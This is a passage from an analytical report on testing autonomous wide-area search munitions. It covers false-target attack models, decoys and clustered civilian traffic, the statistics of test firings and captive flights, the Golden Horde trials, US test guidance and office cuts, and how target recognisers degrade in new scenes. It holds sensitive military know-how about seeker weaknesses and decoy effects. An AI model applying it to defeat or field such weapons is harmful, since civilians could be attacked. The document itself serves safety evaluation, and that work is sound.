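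Designers could instead limit how far from the target's last known position the munition may search. A radius of 400 m encloses about 0.5 km², which keeps the chance of a false-target attack at about 5% if the munition examines each object once and no new traffic arrives. A vehicle moving at 10 m/s could leave this circle in 40 seconds, so the munition would lose some targets that a wider search might have found again.

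A tighter radius does not always reduce the number of successful attacks, however. Kish and colleagues model a target that is probably near a known point, with a standard deviation of 0.5 km if their distance unit is a kilometre, as it is in Kish's dissertation. There are five false targets per km², and the munition spirals outwards to 5 km, or ten standard deviations. With a 20% cap on false-target attacks and a fixed threshold, it attacks the real target on only about 6% of flights, because nearly all the ground it covers has false targets but almost no chance of containing the real one. When Kish and colleagues let the threshold change, the best plan is to switch the sensor off partway out, and earlier when the cap is tighter.

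Stopping the search at 1 km has a similar effect and is easier to enforce. By the same formulas, a munition that recognises 70% of real targets would then attack the real target on about 54% of flights and a false one on about 19%, which is still within the cap.

### Clusters, repeated errors and decoys

The formulas are exact only if their assumptions hold, and the weakest assumption is probably that false targets are scattered at random. Civilian objects cluster on roads and at markets, ports and car parks. Jacques points out that a munition looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert would attack far fewer false targets than one looking for a command van around a motorway junction.

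Suppose that ten search areas of equal size have an average m of 0.5, but all the acceptable false targets are in one area, which contains a lorry park. A planner using the average would expect 39% of empty searches in each area to end in a false-target attack. The actual figure is zero in nine areas and over 99% in the tenth, an average of about 10%. The random model therefore overstates the total number of false-target attacks but understates the risk in the area with the lorry park. Planners need a density figure specific to the area and time of day.

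Clustering also changes the reacquisition estimate. If a lorry can only flee along one road, it could be anywhere along 2.4 km of it after 120 seconds, and this length grows in proportion to time, not time squared. But the other lorries are on the road too, so an average density of acceptable false targets that includes the fields on either side could be far too low for the strip the munition searches.

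Another assumption is that recognition errors are independent. But if a munition mistakes a fuel tanker for a missile launcher because the two have similar shapes, a second munition with the same software may well make the same mistake. Jacques gives an example with three kinds of false target. The software accepts the first kind as a real target 5% of the time, the second 10% and the third 20%. The three kinds make up 60%, 10% and 30% of the false targets, so the average chance of acceptance is 10%. If one munition has already accepted a false target, that target is more likely to be of the easily mistaken kind, so the chance that a second munition also accepts it is 14.5%.

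Correlated errors reduce the protection gained by requiring two munitions to agree before attacking. Jacques considers pairs of munitions that attack only if both accept the object. When the munitions would accept 0.05 false targets per km² and have fairly lethal warheads, this rule raises the expected chance of success from about 20% to 49%. At one-tenth of that rate, it lowers the chance slightly, from 72% to 70%, because the second munition sometimes rejects a real target. These estimates assume independent errors, in which case two munitions that each accept a given false target 10% of the time will both accept it 1% of the time. In Jacques's three-type example, the figure is 1.45%. If the software always accepts the same one false target in ten and never accepts the others, the figure is 10%, and the second munition adds no protection.

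A munition that passes the same false target several times is less likely to attack it if its judgement tends to be the same on each pass. If it makes ten passes, with an independent 10% chance of error on each, the probability that it attacks is 65%. If it makes the same judgement on every pass, the probability stays at 10%. The models take the tendency of errors to repeat as an input, so it has to be measured in recognition experiments.

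Students at the institute also found limits to cooperation in their simulations. Gozaydin (2003), in *Analysis of Cooperative Behavior for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, found that cooperating munitions made significantly fewer false-target attacks but also killed significantly fewer targets. Gillen (2001), in *Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search*, studied munitions that join in attacking the same target. Joint attacks helped make up for weak warheads but not for a high rate of false-target attacks.

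Decoys are harder to fit into the models, even though Kish counts them as false targets. An enemy places decoys where it expects a munition to search, rather than at random, and designs them to match the target profile. The software might reject 98% of ordinary lorries but accept a good decoy as often as a real launcher. If a search area contains one launcher and three such decoys, and the munition is equally likely to meet the four in any order, it will attack the launcher on at most 25% of flights, whatever the threshold, because a higher threshold makes it reject decoys and launchers in the same proportion.

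Attacking a decoy in an empty field mostly wastes a munition, but an enemy may park decoys or real launchers among civilian vehicles. It can also move the launcher away and leave the decoys, so that every attack is on a false target. Planners can estimate m from seeker trials and intelligence about the area, but the enemy can change it overnight.

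## Test firings, captive flights and simulation

The search formulas need measured inputs, such as how often a seeker recognises a real target and how many false targets it accepts per square kilometre. Armed forces can get these numbers from test firings, captive flights and simulations.

In a test firing, a crew launches the munition on a range and it flies the whole sequence from release to impact. Only a test firing exercises the launcher, navigation, seeker, fuze and warhead together, but each one uses up a munition and needs a safety area large enough for a munition that goes astray. In captive flight, an aircraft carries the seeker over terrain without releasing anything, and engineers record which targets the seeker selects. This uses flying hours, but the seeker can be flown again the next day. In a simulation, the munition's software runs in a computer model of the world. The model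 is expensive to build, but each extra run costs very little.

### What a run of clean firings proves

Suppose a munition fails on a fraction p of its flights, and that each flight is independent of the others. The chance of n flights in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can take as their upper bound the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

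When n is large, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The last two columns of the table are based on a hypothetical munition that costs $100,000 and a test range that can fire two per working day.

| Firings without a failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Chance of such a run if the true rate is 1% | Cost of munitions | Range time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
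| 1 | 95% | 99% | $0.1 million | half a day |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% | $3 million | 3 weeks |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% | $30 million | 30 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost zero | $300 million | 6 years |

A munition that fails on average once in 20 flights still has a 21% chance of completing 30 test firings without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need 299 firings if none fails and 473 if one does. Few programmes could afford the 3,000 firings needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000, and the designers would probably change the munition during the six years those firings would take.

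The bound also covers only what the testers counted as a failure. If the range contains only one old tank on bare sand, thirty hits on it put an upper bound of 9.5% on the rate of duds and misses, but a munition that would accept any lorry as a tank could get the same result. To measure false-target attacks, testers have to put false targets on the range, and their results then apply only to the kinds of object and the spacing they chose.

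Firings are often not independent either. Suppose a team fires six munitions a day for five days, and sun, wind and target layout hardly change within a day. In the extreme case, where all six firings on a day must succeed or fail together, the team has only five independent results, and the upper bound rises from 9.5% to 45%. Spreading the firings over more days and sites costs more but gives more information per munition.

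Publicly reported trials of search munitions have been much smaller than this. A complete LOCAAS found and destroyed a target in March 2003, but one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. The run-time monitor on the X-62 aircraft completed all 14 test points. That would bound its failure rate at about 19% if the points were independent, but they came from only five flights. Such demonstrations show that a design can work, but they provide little evidence of how often it will fail.

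### What captive flight adds

A seeker carried on an aircraft can pass thousands of objects in a day. When it locks onto the wrong one, engineers can record the mistake, reset the seeker and continue, whereas a test firing ends with the first attack. The natural measure for these flights is therefore the number of false acceptances per square kilometre.

If false acceptances have an average density a, the search formulas put the chance of meeting none over an area A at e^(−aA). Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of a = 3/A. A captive-flight programme that covers 3,000 km² without a false acceptance therefore bounds the rate at about 0.001 per km². For a munition that searches 50 km² containing no real target, the chance of a false-target attack is then at most:

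1 − e^(−0.001 × 50) ≈ 4.9%

The seeker covers 3,000 km² in ten hours at 5 km² per minute, the search rate in one of Kish's examples. Testers could get the same bound by firing 60 munitions if each searched a different 50 km² and attacked nothing. To lower the bound on the risk to 1%, they would need to fly the seeker over about 15,000 km², which takes 50 hours, or fire about 300 munitions.

A captive-flight programme that does record mistakes can be informative too. Four false acceptances over 3,000 km² give an upper bound of about 0.003 per km², so the risk of at least one false acceptance in a 50 km² search is up to 14%. The testers also know which four objects the seeker accepted. If all four were fuel tankers, they can ask the designers to improve the target profile, or tell planners to keep the munition away from depots.

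Bounds drawn from captive flights hold only for terrain and traffic like those the testers flew over. Peacetime flights leave out much of what a seeker would encounter in war, such as burnt-out vehicles and columns of refugees, and testers can rarely fly seekers over the country where their forces expect to fight.

Repeated flights over one area are a poor substitute for flights over new ground. Suppose a team flies over the same 50 km² sixty times, on days when the same vehicles are parked there, and the software classifies each vehicle the same way on every pass. The aircraft has covered 3,000 km² in total, but the flights provide only as much evidence as a single pass over the 50 km². The upper bound is then 0.06 per km², which allows a risk of up to 95% of a false-target attack in a different area of the same size. Repeat flights are better for testing whether a change of light or weather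 alters how the seeker classifies the same object.

Captive flight is also a cheap way to measure reacquisition. A driver can take the target vehicle behind a building while similar vehicles wait on the other side, and the team can record which vehicle the seeker picks up next. If the seeker lost the target sixty times and never switched to another vehicle, the upper bound on the switching rate would be about 5% for that kind of scene.

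In a captive flight, the aircraft carrying the seeker follows its own route whichever target the seeker selects. A real munition that turned towards the wrong vehicle might lose sight of the right one, but the aircraft keeps both in view, which gives the seeker a chance to correct the error. The aircraft also has to pull up before the last part of the dive, when the target fills the image and the munition has the least time to recover from an error, so test firings have to cover those final seconds.

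### How engineers validate a simulation

A munition may meet too many different conditions for test firings or captive flights to cover. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists weather, terrain, background traffic and enemy action among the relevant factors, and estimates that their combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions. Simulations that run faster than real time can examine very large numbers of these combinations. However, the guidebook recommends simulation only as a complement to live testing, and warns of a "reality gap" when a model leaves out real-world uncertainties or interactions.

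A million simulated flights without a failure would put an upper limit of three in a million on the simulated munition's failure rate. But if the real seeker misreads wet tarmac once in 200 flights, and the simulation does not include wet tarmac, that failure will not appear however many flights are simulated.

Engineers validate a simulation by comparing its results with data from physical tests. They can recreate a captive flight in the model, with the same route, vehicles and weather, and check whether the simulated seeker selects the same targets. This works best with flights that were not used to build or adjust the model, since a model adjusted to fit ten flights will agree with those ten.

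Comparing only hits and misses is a weak check of a simulation. If 27 of 30 test firings hit, the true hit rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 74% to 98%, so engineers cannot use the firings to tell a good simulation that predicts 90% from a poor one that predicts 75%. They learn more by comparing intermediate results, such as the distance at which the seeker locks and the recognition score it gives each object. A single captive flight can produce thousands of these. Agreement on scores in clear weather is not evidence that the simulation is accurate in fog.

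The simulated munition needs to be realistic, as does the scenery. The Department of Defense guidebook advises testers to run the real system's exact software where practical and to use government-owned simulations, so that the developer's goals do not shape the evaluation. In a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, engineers connect the munition's real electronics to the model and feed them artificial signals. This can reveal delays and faulty connections that a software-only simulation would miss.

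### Choosing scenarios from a declared envelope

Testers have to choose which of the trillions of possible scenarios to run. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) discusses a method from automated driving, in which developers declare the conditions in which a car should work, such as types of road, weather and speed. Testers then sample scenarios from that declared space and claim coverage only of that space. The paper is about AI agents that assist military headquarters, and it leaves out narrow rule-based systems and conventional machine learning, so it applies to munitions only by analogy. For a munition, the declared space would be the operating envelope.

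Testers might describe the envelope with ten factors, such as time of day, ground cover and traffic density, each with four levels, which gives 4¹⁰, or just over a million, combinations. A few dozen well-chosen scenarios can cover every pair of levels at least once, for example snow with low sun and snow with heavy traffic. These tests find failures that depend on one or two factors, but may miss a failure that needs snow, low sun and heavy traffic together. Testers therefore usually add scenarios at the edges of the envelope and others that an automated search identifies as likely to cause failures.

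Testers can also save effort by grouping inputs that should produce the same behaviour and testing one from each group. Richard and colleagues give an invented example of how this can fail, in which an AI agent proposes moving a maintenance unit and also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack starts. A tester could file both as "unit reassignments" and check only the harmless one. Similarly, a tester who puts all lorries in one group might test a flatbed but not a crane lorry whose raised arm looks like a missile launcher.

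The selection of test conditions also affects what a failure rate means. Suppose a munition attacks a false target on 0.1% of flights in clear air and 10% in fog. Its average rate is about 0.6% if 5% of test flights are in fog, and about 5% if half are. A single published rate is therefore of little use to a commander without the mix of conditions behind it.

An enemy, unlike fog, can respond to the munition. If they learn that the seeker confuses launchers with crane lorries, they may park launchers beside cranes, which would make a combination that was rare in the test plan the usual one in the field. Richard and colleagues make this point about military headquarters, where the operating space is contested and much harder to specify than a road network. A search munition with a narrow task has the same problem, although its designers can at least specify its sensor, search area and permitted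 target types.

A structured hazard analysis can reveal scenarios that nobody thought to list. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a 2023 case in which a team applied one to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety checks but before the flight tests. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. The issues included inadequate built-in limits on the aircraft and ambiguous handovers between the software and a person.

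### Why a software change weakens earlier results

A test result applies to one version of the software. Suppose a munition completes 300 firings without a failure, its designers then update the recognition software, and the new version completes 30 firings without a failure. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.9% if the old results still count and 9.5% if they do not. The right bound is probably between these figures, but the firings alone do not show where.

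Learned recognition software makes it harder to judge whether earlier test results still apply. Retraining it to recognise one new launcher may also change how it scores every other vehicle. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the US Department of Defense's procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, notes that training is partly random, so the same data can produce different models on different runs. Compressing a model to fit the munition's computer may change its behaviour again, so results from the laboratory version do not automatically apply to the installed one.

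Engineers can run sensor recordings from captive flights through the old and new versions of the software and examine every object that the two classify differently. If they differ on three objects out of 100,000, and all three are launchers that only the new version recognises, much of the evidence from testing the old version probably still holds. If the new version also accepts 40 tankers that the old one rejected, the team can find the problem before firing anything. But replay cannot show how the munition would have flown after making a different choice.

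Designers can also separate critical software from the rest, so that changing the file format for mission plans, for example, does not affect the recognition software. If the separation is real, test teams need to repeat fewer trials after such a change.

Test results can also go out of date even when nobody has changed the software. Richard and colleagues worry about AI agents that store memories and so drift from the version testers examined. A munition that starts every flight from the same stored program avoids this, but its surroundings still change. A new model of civilian lorry may appear on the roads, or an enemy may repaint its launchers. Their paper suggests attaching expiry conditions to evidence and making someone responsible for them. For a munition, those conditions could include a new target profile, a new region or a new enemy decoy. Some changes also raise the legal question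 of whether the state must review the weapon again.

### The Golden Horde trials

Golden Horde was a US Air Force programme to make bombs cooperate after release. Engineers fitted Small Diameter Bombs, a type of guided glide bomb, with radios, a processor and a seeker that homes in on GPS jammers. Before the flight, a mission planner loaded rules of engagement and a list of approved "plays", group behaviours that the bombs could switch on when preset conditions were met. The Air Force called the bombs semi-autonomous because they could act only within these rules and plays, but they could still choose among targets after release without human approval.

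The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies* describes the first trial, on 15 December 2020. An F-16 released two bombs, which made radio contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. The jammer was not the highest-priority target under the preset rules, so the bombs worked together to identify the two targets that ranked highest. Because the wrong software had been loaded, the collaboration program's guidance commands never reached the navigation system. Without new target positions, the bombs hit a fail-safe location. The laboratory called the demonstration an important step, while Janes' *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration* called it only a partial success.

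The team corrected the software and checked it in hardware-in-the-loop simulations. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* (2021) reports that on 19 February 2021 four bombs identified a target that appeared during the flight, divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times. The last trial, on 25 May 2021, used six bombs from two aircraft. The laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021) reports that a ground station sent the bombs a new high-priority target in flight, and that two bombs made a synchronised attack on one location.

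The fallback in the first trial worked because it did not depend on the part that had failed. The bombs already had a safe position to fly to and needed a message only to go elsewhere. If a munition must instead wait for an order to divert to safety, a failure in the link or the software also disables the fallback.

However, this fallback protects only against a missing command. If the faulty software had sent the navigation system a valid position for the wrong object, the bombs would presumably have flown there. A fail-safe position is also much easier to keep clear on a test range than in a war.

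The first trial also shows the value of testing the whole munition in the exact form that will fly. The bombs communicated, applied their rules and ranked the targets, but a wrong software load kept those decisions from having any effect. Testing each part separately could easily have missed the error. A rehearsal with the real electronics and final software would probably have caught it, and an automatic check of the software version before take-off might have too.

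The trials are weak statistical evidence. The programme dropped 12 bombs in three missions, but both bombs in the first mission missed their chosen targets for the same reason, so it is safer to count three missions than 12 independent firings. The two missions after the correction would be compatible with a mission failure rate of up to 78%. The laboratory's accounts give no miss distances and do not mention any civilian objects or decoys among the possible targets. The trials therefore show that bombs can divide up targets under preset rules, but not how often they would choose a false target.

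The Air Force had no plans to put the technology into service on these bombs. It cancelled later flights that would have added a decoy missile and moved the work to the Colosseum, a simulation environment that pairs real weapons with digital copies. Simulation allows many more trials, but the programme had flight data from only three missions to validate the digital copies of the bombs.

### US test guidance

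US practice separates developmental testing, in which engineers look for faults while the design can still change, from operational testing, in which the military judges whether a system works in realistic use. In 2025 the Department of Defense published two guidebooks on developmental testing, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February and one on autonomous systems in September. The second excludes "automatic systems without complex rules", which might leave out a simple anti-radar munition even though nobody can predict which radar it will hit. The guidebook on autonomous systems is also only advisory, and it does not claim that its methods are enough to guarantee success.

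The manual on operational testing has more force. It requires an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the training data and that the developers never see, to guard against software that has in effect memorised its test. The set should represent real operations, include unfamiliar conditions and grow over time. The manual also calls for a plan to monitor the system after fielding, a way to detect changes in incoming data, and support for returning to an earlier version if problems appear.

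One provision requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, both across its operating envelope and when it leaves the conditions in which it should perform. For a search munition, testers could show operators a map with several possible targets, ask which one the munition will attack, and compare the answers with the results of captive flights or simulations.

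The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which people train software on labelled examples, such as pictures of vehicles. It does not yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Its procedures would therefore only partly cover a munition that learned its search pattern that way.

Both the manual and the autonomous-systems guidebook expect testing to continue after a system enters service. The guidebook explains that complete testing beforehand is often impossible and that many of the most serious failures are very rare. Continued testing works less well for expendable munitions, which usually destroy their own data. Armed forces could keep flying captive seekers from the same production batches, but that would require money and aircraft long after they bought the munitions.

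CNAS (2025), the think tank where Scharre works, adds that technical scores for a system or its parts may not correspond directly to performance in operations, and recommends revising the measures as testing proceeds. It also argues that test safety rules should reflect the lower risk to human life when a system has no crew. Such rules could allow more trials for the same money. The argument is weaker for a munition with a live warhead and a wide search area, which can endanger people far from the launch point.

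### The cuts at the Pentagon's test office

The manual came from the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress requires and which oversees tests of major weapons. On 27 May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives its previous strength as 94, so the order removed just over half the posts. The order also ended contractor support, although the office could ask for some back after 60 days.

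In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth argued for the cuts by citing an internal review, which had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He said the office would keep its statutory duties and the department would save more than $300 million a year. Slow testing may leave troops fighting with older weapons, and a second office that checks the same data may add delay without finding more faults. But the memorandum does not name the redundant functions, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them mattered for autonomous weapons.

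Critics argue that the cuts to the office put troops at risk. An August 2026 letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) cites a fact sheet making this argument from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, and a USNI News report that the budget of the office facing cuts would fall by 80%.

The best public evidence comes from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. It found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the test office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The test office also cut the number of programmes on its oversight list in 2025. GAO suggests that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of classified programmes and those on a faster acquisition route, and whether the Pentagon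 should replace a contractor-managed store of digital test data with its own.

GAO's findings concern oversight and do not show that the cuts have let a faulty weapon reach troops. The armed services still run their own tests. But the loss of expertise could matter more for search munitions than for many other weapons, because a clean test record can easily seem like stronger evidence than it is. An overloaded reviewer may accept 30 successful firings without checking whether the range contained any false targets or whether the software has changed since.

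## Experiments on target recognition in changed conditions

Armed forces rarely publish their seekers' errors on captive flights, but academic and government researchers publish experiments that test the recognition step alone on stored images of vehicles. These researchers can change one condition, such as the ground behind the vehicle, and count how many more mistakes the software makes.

### How researchers train and score recognition software

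To train a recogniser, people label thousands of images with the type of vehicle in each. A training program then adjusts the recogniser's internal settings until its answers match most of the labels. The developers hold some of the labelled images out of training and use them to score the recogniser. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-out images that the recogniser labels correctly.

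Developers commonly split one collection of images at random into training and test sets, as Colijn and Podar (2025) note in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*. This catches software that has only memorised its training images. But the test images usually show the same vehicles on the same ground through the same sensor. Two views of one lorry from slightly different directions are almost identical, and a random split often puts one in each set. A high score therefore shows that the recogniser can handle more images from that collection, but it may do much worse elsewhere.

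### MSTAR and the grass around the tanks

The best-known dataset for this research is MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten vehicles, mostly military, that two US military research bodies released in the 1990s. An aircraft took the images with synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from echoes collected along the flight path. More than half of the studies on recognising targets in such images still use MSTAR, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

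In MSTAR's standard operating condition, the training and test images differ very little. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) reports 3,671 training images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal and 3,203 test images taken at 15 degrees. The extended operating conditions are harder. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) lists steeper angles of 30 and 45 degrees, different versions of the same vehicle, and added noise.

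Modern networks score about 99% in the standard condition. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every image and trained a network on the remaining narrow frame of ground. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The surrounding ground evidently differs enough between vehicle types to help identify them, a problem researchers had warned about in 2004 and 2005. A network shown only the vehicle scored 98.5%. Because a network can use either the vehicle or the ground, the 99% score does not show which it relies on.

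### New places, angles and distances

Liu and colleagues built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. They used a radar on a drone to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, at four angles. When they split the images at random between training and testing, their best method identified 96.4% of the test vehicles correctly. When they trained the same method on sandstone and bare soil and tested it in a city, a factory area and woodland, it identified 19.5%. The best of the ten methods they tested in the new scenes identified 33.6%.

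The new-scene test used less than a third as many training images as the random one, which could explain part of the fall. Shaya repeated the test with another network, which scored 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% in the new scenes, so a shortage of images is not the main reason. Removing the background raised the new-scene score to 30.8%, which means that the backgrounds the network had learned in training were misleading it. Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint, but its new-scene score is within the range that Liu and colleagues report.

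Viewing angle matters almost as much. Shaya trained networks on the same number of images and varied only the radar's downward viewing angles. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Training on more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same, although it might with more images. Compass direction has a similar effect. Liu and colleagues trained on views from one-sixth of the compass, and their best method scored 29% on the rest. Changing the radar frequency band reduced accuracy much less, with a best score of 89.2%.

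Infrared recognisers have the same weakness. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to recognise four vehicle types at distances of 1 to 2.5 km, using US Army video filmed in a desert by day and night. Its mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, was 99.6 out of 100 at the training distances and 37.7 at 3 km. About 30% of its "T-72 tank" detections at 3 km were wrong, compared with 0.4% at the training distances. Some of the wrong detections may have been real tanks with a badly placed box around them. A munition could avoid the problem by waiting until it is closer to identify a target, but an operator would then have less time to stop the attack.

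*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on an easier task, finding vehicles of any kind in infrared images from drones. The detector scored 63.3 mAP on the image collections it was trained on, 50.8 on a similar new collection, and 25.6 on one filmed from only 5 to 20 m up. The scoring required more accurately placed bounding boxes than Safdar's did, so the two studies can be compared only by how far their scores fell.

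| Experiment | What changed | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, 40 vehicle types (Liu and colleagues) | New scenes | 96.4% | 19.5% |
| Radar, 40 vehicle types (Shaya) | New scenes | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Radar, 40 vehicle types (Shaya) | Angle 45 degrees from training | 83–89% | 26% |
| Infrared, 4 vehicle types (Safdar and colleagues) | 3 km instead of 1–2.5 km | 99.6 mAP | 37.7 mAP |
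| Infrared, any vehicle (Eker and colleagues) | Similar new collection | 63.3 mAP | 50.8 mAP |
| Infrared, any vehicle (Eker and colleagues) | Much lower flight | 63.3 mAP | 25.6 mAP |

The table does not cover weather. Liu and colleagues mostly flew at night, in light wind and without rain, so their results don't show how rain or snow would affect target recognition.

A wrong label can lead to a false-target attack only if it is the target's label, so mistaking one family car for another makes no difference to a munition that attacks neither. The search formulas give a rough idea of how the fall in accuracy could affect the risk of such an attack. Suppose a munition searches for one of the 40 types, has to label every vehicle it meets, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other labels. With Shaya's two scores, it would mistake another vehicle for its target 0.08% of the time in familiar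 scenes and 2% of the time in new ones. If the search area contains 50 other vehicles on average and the real target has gone, the chance of a false-target attack rises from about 4% to about 63%. A real munition would also have a recognition threshold, and its mistakes would concentrate on lookalikes, so these figures show only how sensitive the risk is to a change of scene.

### Can better training data close the gap?

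The most reliable remedy is to train on images from the place where the munition will be used. When Eker and colleagues added real infrared images from the new settings, the detector's scores rose from 50.8 to 67.5 and from 25.6 to 52.3. Armed forces may not have such images before a war, but they may well have colour photographs. Eker and colleagues also used generative AI to turn colour photographs of the new settings into artificial infrared images. Training on these and on greyscale copies of the photographs raised the scores to 62.4 and 41.6, more than half of the improvement from real infrared images. One image generator, however, sometimes moved the vehicles, so the labels no longer fitted and the scores fell below those of the detector with no extra data.

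Training on a larger and more general collection has helped less. SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images of many kinds, scored 19.5% in Liu and colleagues' new scenes. In Shaya's version of the test, it scored lower (16.8%) and relied more on the background than a network first trained on ordinary photographs. Neither study trained on four scenes and tested on the fifth, which would show how much variety in the training scenes helps.

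### Unfamiliar vehicles and decoys

Armed forces can't collect images of every vehicle from every angle. Shaya simulated this by training a network on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, and of ten other types only at an angle 45 degrees away. Accuracy on those ten was 9%, compared with 22.4% when the training images included no type at the test angle. The network misidentified 89.5% of the images of those ten as one of the other 30 types. It had apparently learned to associate the test angle with only those 30. Its accuracy on the 30 types was 69%, so a tester who checked only those would have missed the problem.

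If one of the 30 is a missile launcher and one of the ten is a crane lorry, this kind of mistake could lead to an attack on a false target. Adding a target to the library may therefore make the software worse at recognising vehicles outside it. This matters more as target lists grow, a trend that Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) describes.

A decoy is an unfamiliar object made to look like a familiar one. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists resistance to deliberate interference as a requirement for a good recogniser, but public measurements with physical decoys are scarce, and armed forces have little reason to reveal which decoys work. Results from experiments with accidental lookalikes are probably too optimistic, because nobody designed those objects to deceive. Older seekers with simpler rules can also be deceived, as the use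 of chaff in the Falklands War showed.

Testers can still measure deception if they separately count the share of decoys that the seeker accepts and the share of real targets that it misses when the enemy hides them. Averaging decoys with ordinary traffic would hide how often the seeker accepts decoys. For example, if 2% of the false targets in a test are decoys and the rest are lorries, a seeker that accepts 80% of the decoys and 1% of the lorries has an average false acceptance rate of under 3%.

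### Confidence scores and declining to attack

Designers usually choose the attack threshold for the recogniser's score, often called a confidence score, in familiar conditions. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a study of unfamiliar objects in photographs, explains that developers commonly pick the value that performs best on a test set of known objects. The detector can then make two errors with an unfamiliar object. It can ignore the object, or label it as a known object with a score above the threshold. Only the second error is dangerous when a munition meets an unfamiliar lorry.

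A small shift in scores can greatly change a munition's error rate, even if the designers chose the threshold carefully. Suppose that the scores of civilian lorries follow a bell curve, and the threshold is three standard deviations above the average lorry. About 0.13% of lorries are then classed as targets. If new terrain raises every lorry's score by one standard deviation, the share rises to 2.3%, which is 17 times as many. If the terrain lowers the scores of real targets, the munition misses more of them. The launching side may not notice either change, because the threshold has not changed.

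Thresholds work only if unfamiliar objects get low scores, but the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) points out that unfamiliar and deliberately deceptive images can both get high ones. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) notes that when an unfamiliar object closely resembles a known type, a high score for that type does not mean there is enough evidence to accept the object as that type.

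Software can also test directly whether an object is unfamiliar. One method is to vary the software's settings slightly and check whether its answer changes, since an unstable answer suggests an unfamiliar object. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) finds that this separates many known and unknown objects but may fail when an unknown object closely resembles a known one. This is a serious weakness for munitions, because the false targets that matter most are those that look like real ones. Such methods could also do worse in a new country, where a munition may meet unfamiliar vehicles, ground and weather all at once.

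Shaya suggests a simpler check, which compares the angle of the current image with the nearest angle in the library for each candidate vehicle and passes the image to a human analyst if the gap is large. A munition can determine its own height and direction of view fairly well, so this check depends much less on the recogniser. Shaya has not tested the rule, and it would not catch a vehicle that is not in the library at all. Shaya also warns that gaps in a library lead to "confident" mistakes, but the experiment counted wrong labels without measuring confidence, so a confidence threshold might have stopped some of these mistakes.

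A munition without a link cannot consult an analyst. If it does not attack, it can keep searching, look again from another angle or end its flight. A second look from an angle that the library covers well should help the software recognise a real target. A second look at a false target can also give the software another chance to mistake it for a real one, as in the search models.

### Fixed signatures beside learned recognition

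Target recognition is easier for an anti-radar seeker because a radar transmits on the same frequency whether it stands on sand or in a city. The background therefore can't mislead the seeker in the way it misled Shaya's networks. The seeker's users can also look for other transmitters that fit its simple rule, which they can't do for a learned recogniser because its rule consists of millions of numbers.

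But the simple rule leaves out almost everything else about the target. If an enemy crew parks its radar beside a school, the radar emits the same signal as it would in an empty field. More testing would not fix this, because a radio signal carries no information about who is near the transmitter.

An image shows the target's surroundings, so designers could train software to call off an attack when it detects people or buses nearby, provided the image is sharp enough and nothing hides them. A recogniser trained only to name vehicles does not make this check. The networks in Shaya's experiments used the surroundings to classify the vehicle, which does not protect bystanders. A learned recogniser might therefore protect bystanders better than an anti-radar seeker, but only if its designers trained it for that purpose and the check also works in unfamiliar places.

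### *Known Unknowns* and classified seekers

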